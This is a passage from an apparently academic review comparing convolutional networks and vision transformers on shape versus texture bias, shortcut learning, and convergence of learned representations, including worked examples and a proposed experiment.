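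Widening the filters from 3 to as many as 31 positions raised ImageNet accuracy only from 82.1% to 83.1%. Training on ImageNet's labels evidently does little to make a network use long-range information, even when its design makes that easy. This may be why the label-trained ViT failed on most of the visual anagrams even though it can connect distant patches.

### CNNs and ViTs under matched conditions

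Early comparisons found a stronger shape bias in ViTs than in convolutional networks. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) tested four ViTs and a ResNet-50 trained on the same images, and all four ViTs had the higher shape bias. However, the ViTs were also larger, with roughly 86 million weights or more against the ResNet's 25 million or so, and their training recipes differed. The ViTs were also more likely to make errors on the same images as people, but the ResNet's choice of wrong category was closer to people's.

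In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 with a ViT closer to it in size, DeiT-S, which has about 22 million weights. Again the ViT had the higher shape bias, but this time the augmentation differed, because DeiT's usual recipe alters training images heavily. Training DeiT-S on stylised images without augmentation gave it a shape-bias score of 0.93 but an accuracy of only 52.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Changing the training images could strongly increase shape bias in this ViT, as in ResNet-50.

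In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effect of the networks' architecture from the effect of how they are trained. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S for 100 passes each through ImageNet, and the two reached nearly the same accuracy. They then tested whether both networks could identify the original object in stylised photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories.

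| Network | Training | Accuracy on stylised photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard CNN recipe | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50 | DeiT's recipe | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Best recipe found | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Learning to copy DeiT-S's answers | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | DeiT's recipe | 13.0% |
| DeiT-S | Learning to copy ResNet-50's answers | 11.9% |

A better training recipe closed about half the gap between the CNN and the ViT. The rest is fairly good evidence that design matters, because the researchers searched for a recipe that suited the CNN and the ViT still did better. But ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and DeiT-S differs from it in other ways besides attention. The test also measures how many objects a network recognises without their usual texture, not which cue it follows when shape and texture conflict.

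Newer CNNs borrow many details from ViTs but keep convolution. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) included one such network, ConvNeXt. Each network had trained with its own best recipe, first on the larger ImageNet collection and then on the usual 1,000 categories. The table shows how often each one chose the category that matched the shape when an image's texture matched a different category.

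| Size | ViT | Swin | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.8% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| Large | 47.2% | 30.1% | 35.2% |

At the smaller size, the ViT and ConvNeXt used shape almost equally. At the larger size, the ViT used it clearly more than the other models. But Swin, which also uses attention, used shape the least at both sizes, so attention alone doesn't guarantee more use of shape.

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared a ViT and a ConvNeXt, each with nearly 90 million weights and 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The ViT had the higher shape-bias score, which seems to conflict with Pinto's result. However, the ViT was trained with a different recipe, and the score is a ratio, so two networks that name equally many shapes can score differently. When both designs learned from the same 400 million captioned images, the gap became marginal. The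 study used models that were already trained, so it could not control the number or quality of training examples each network saw.

Results can vary more within one architecture family than between families. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025), a large ConvNeXt, which is a CNN, scored 0.35 for shape bias and a large Swin transformer scored 0.36, while other CNNs ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested models trained on the standard ImageNet set on objects broken into fragments. CNNs averaged 32.5% accuracy and ViTs 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

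Other tests suggest that different designs also share a weakness in processing overall shape. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023) notes that the Frankenstein silhouettes of Baker and Elder did not disrupt CNNs, ViTs or a network with feedback connections. In its own experiments, plain CNNs did not combine shape information across the image. Networks with feedback, or with connections that skip layers, combined it weakly in their middle layers and then lost it.

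The comparisons suggest that older CNNs rely on texture partly because of their design, but that modern CNNs and ViTs differ much less when their data and accuracy are similar. Kayyam's view that texture bias is fundamental to convolution is therefore hard to accept. None of the comparisons changed only attention while keeping the training images, training recipe and model size the same.

### Keeping only the strongest responses

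In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a smaller change to CNNs, inspired by the visual cortex, where only a few neurons respond strongly to any one image. For each filter, they kept the largest K percent of responses by magnitude across all positions and set the rest to zero.

They first applied this to AlexNet and VGG-16 after training. With K at 10 or 20, shape bias rose to about the level of the ViTs in their comparison, or higher. Because the training images and weights stayed the same, the increase must come from how the network used the responses it already had. To see what the weaker responses contained, they generated images that matched only those responses. These images showed mostly texture and colour and had lost much of the original structure.

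They also trained ResNet-18 with such a layer on two sets of ten ImageNet categories. Accuracy on stylised photographs rose from 49.3% to 55.4% on one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% on the other. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose slightly, so here better shape recognition did not reduce accuracy elsewhere.

But these categories had distinctive shapes, and ten are far easier to separate than 1,000. A small piece of contour can also produce a strong response. That would explain Doshi and colleagues' finding that such networks gave more shape answers but were no better at visual anagrams. The method changes which local evidence the network uses, but doesn't make it better at comparing distant parts.

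### Why easy features win

Design could also affect which features a network learns. In 2020, Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks usually represented one feature more strongly, typically the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network with a linear classifier. Networks sometimes relied on a less predictive feature because it had a simpler relationship to the label.

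Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that could explain such results. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. To vary them separately, the researchers generated artificial data with a "core" feature that was more predictive and a "shortcut" feature that was more available.

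The label y is either +1 or −1. Each feature z follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ when y is +1 and on −μ when y is −1. Predictivity is the probability that z has the same sign as y, so it increases with μ. The network doesn't receive the two features directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers:

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

Here s is the shortcut and c is the core feature. Each w is a random direction in the list, and α controls availability by setting how strongly the feature appears there. The researchers also made features less available by passing them through random nonlinear layers.

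In one of their settings, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, but the shortcut is 64 times as strong:

| | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivity | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| μ | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Strength α | 1 | 64 |
| α times μ | 1.28 | About 66 |

The statistically best classifier would rely more on the core feature. At the correlation of 0.6 that the researchers set between the features, it would give z_c about two and a half times the weight of z_s. The features' strengths would make no difference, because a classifier can rescale its inputs. But Hermann and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of α and μ. In this example, the shortcut's product is much larger, and it would still be larger at any strength above about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

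The derivation assumes a very wide network and uses approximations, but the experiments support its main point. Trained networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and this excess grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little of this bias.

Gradient training helps explain why. It changes a weight by an amount that depends on the size of its input, so strong features initially gain influence faster. Once the shortcut classifies most examples correctly, the loss is low and there is less pressure to learn anything else. This resembles the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which deep networks learn the strongest patterns first.

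In an image, a feature is more available when it covers more area. The researchers gave a ResNet-18 network images of a circle and a square, in which the colour of each shape predicted the label. The network was biased towards the larger shape even when that shape's colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds, it relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified. This excess reliance shrank when the researchers removed parts of the background or its colour. The background texture in the original cue-conflict images also has the advantage of covering a larger area.

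However, a cue doesn't have to be large for a network to rely on it. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* describes experiments in which the colour of a single pixel indicated the category, and CNNs relied heavily on that pixel instead of the object. ViTs take shortcuts too. Pinto and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph, so that either part was enough to predict the label. Both CNNs and ViTs relied on the digit. Their accuracy stayed above 95% when the researchers randomised the photograph, but fell to about 50%, or chance, when they randomised the digit.

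A feature's availability depends on both the data and the architecture. The same network changes its preference when a feature covers more of the image, and networks with and without nonlinear units rely on different features when trained on the same data. Augmentation can change either how well a feature predicts the label or how available it is. For example, recolouring makes colour a worse predictor, while blur makes fur harder to extract without making it less typical of dogs.

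In real images, it is also hard to separate a feature's availability from how well it predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a way to measure availability in a trained network, but the measured value rises when the feature predicts the label better. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

### Do different networks end up with similar representations?

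Designs that prefer different cues may still arrange objects in similar ways. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, tested how well 224 models predicted activity in the human visual cortex. They compared models that differed mainly in one factor, such as architecture, training goal or training images. CNNs and ViTs did about equally well, and so did models trained with and without captions. The training images made the largest and most consistent difference.

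This supports the data explanation, but similar scores don't mean the models had the same representations. Conwell and colleagues found clear differences between models that predicted the brain equally well, and suggested that the usual methods of comparison may be too flexible. A method that fits new weights to each model's features can extract the relevant information from very different representations.

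*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. The argument is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and that larger networks are better able to find those that work for many.

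To measure convergence, they take a set of items and find each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks. The agreement is the average share of neighbours in common:

agreement = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Two networks' agreement on an item can be measured as the share of its nearest neighbours that they have in common. If a photograph of a beagle has ten neighbours in each network and three are the same, its agreement is 0.3. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by using pictures and their captions as the items. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest scores were about 0.16. They leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

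Later work has narrowed the claim. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) finds that agreement between separately trained models depends on how much information their data share, and that more agreement doesn't always go with better performance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing the scores with those for shuffled items, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Different networks may therefore all place a beagle near other dogs but differ in how they place dogs relative to birds or cars.

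### Matching objects without their names

Nearest-neighbour agreement, like ordinary similarity analysis, requires knowing which item in one system corresponds to which in the other. The unsupervised matching of Takahashi and colleagues, published in the journal *Neural Networks* in March 2026, does not. It looks for the correspondence Γ that minimises:

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² · Γ_ik · Γ_jl

The sum runs over all i, j, k and l. D_ij is the distance between objects i and j for people, D′_kl is the distance between objects k and l in the network, and Γ_ik is how strongly the method pairs i with k. The sum is small when objects that are close together for people are paired with objects that are close together in the network.

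Suppose people place dog and cat 0.2 apart, dog and car 0.9, and cat and car 0.8, and a network places the same pairs 0.3, 1.0 and 0.7 apart. Counting each pair of objects once, the correct pairing gives a sum of squared differences of 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.03, while swapping dog and cat gives 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.09. The method therefore chooses the correct pairing, because its sum is smaller.

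Architecture doesn't seem to explain why this method worked so much better for some caption-trained models than for label-free ones. A caption-trained ViT matched 26.2% of objects correctly and a caption-trained ResNet-50 around 20%, while a ResNet-50 trained without labels matched none. The two ResNets differed in both their training photographs and their training objectives, so either or both could account for the gap between them.

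### Structure in the world or shared photographs?

If CNNs, ViTs and people group objects similarly, one explanation is that the groups exist in the world. Rosch and colleagues argued that features such as wings and feathers occur together, and any good learner might discover this. But most vision models learn from photographs that people took, selected and posted online. People choose the subject, place it near the centre and often add a label or caption. Networks could group objects similarly because their training data reflect the same human choices.

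Agreement between images and text doesn't settle whether architecture decides the grouping, because the people who write the text see the same world and share a vocabulary. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) applied unsupervised matching to colour similarity judgements from people and from the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model learns from text alone, such a correspondence can't come from shared photographs, but it could come from what people write about colour.

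The networks that Orhan and Lake trained on head-camera videos are better evidence, because they formed similar clusters even though each learned from a different child's video. Networks can therefore form similar broad groups without training on the same photographs. However, Orhan and Lake trained the networks with the same method and defined the clusters using ImageNet's categories.

A more decisive experiment would use two artificial worlds with the same outlines and surface patterns. In one world, objects that behave alike and appear in the same places would share an outline but vary in surface pattern, and in the other the reverse would hold. Researchers could record several separate video collections in each world, placing the cameras at random so that nobody chose what to show. They could then train CNNs and ViTs of similar size on each collection, without labels or captions and with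 the same augmentation, and compare all the networks on new objects.

If structure in the world drives the agreement, networks should group the new objects alike when they were trained on the same world, but not otherwise, regardless of their design or image collection. If shared images drive it, agreement should fall sharply between networks trained on different collections from the same world. If architecture determines the grouping, all the CNNs should resemble one another more than they resemble the ViTs, even across worlds. The researchers would also need to test untrained networks, because two networks can group pictures alike simply because some of the pictures have similar pixels.
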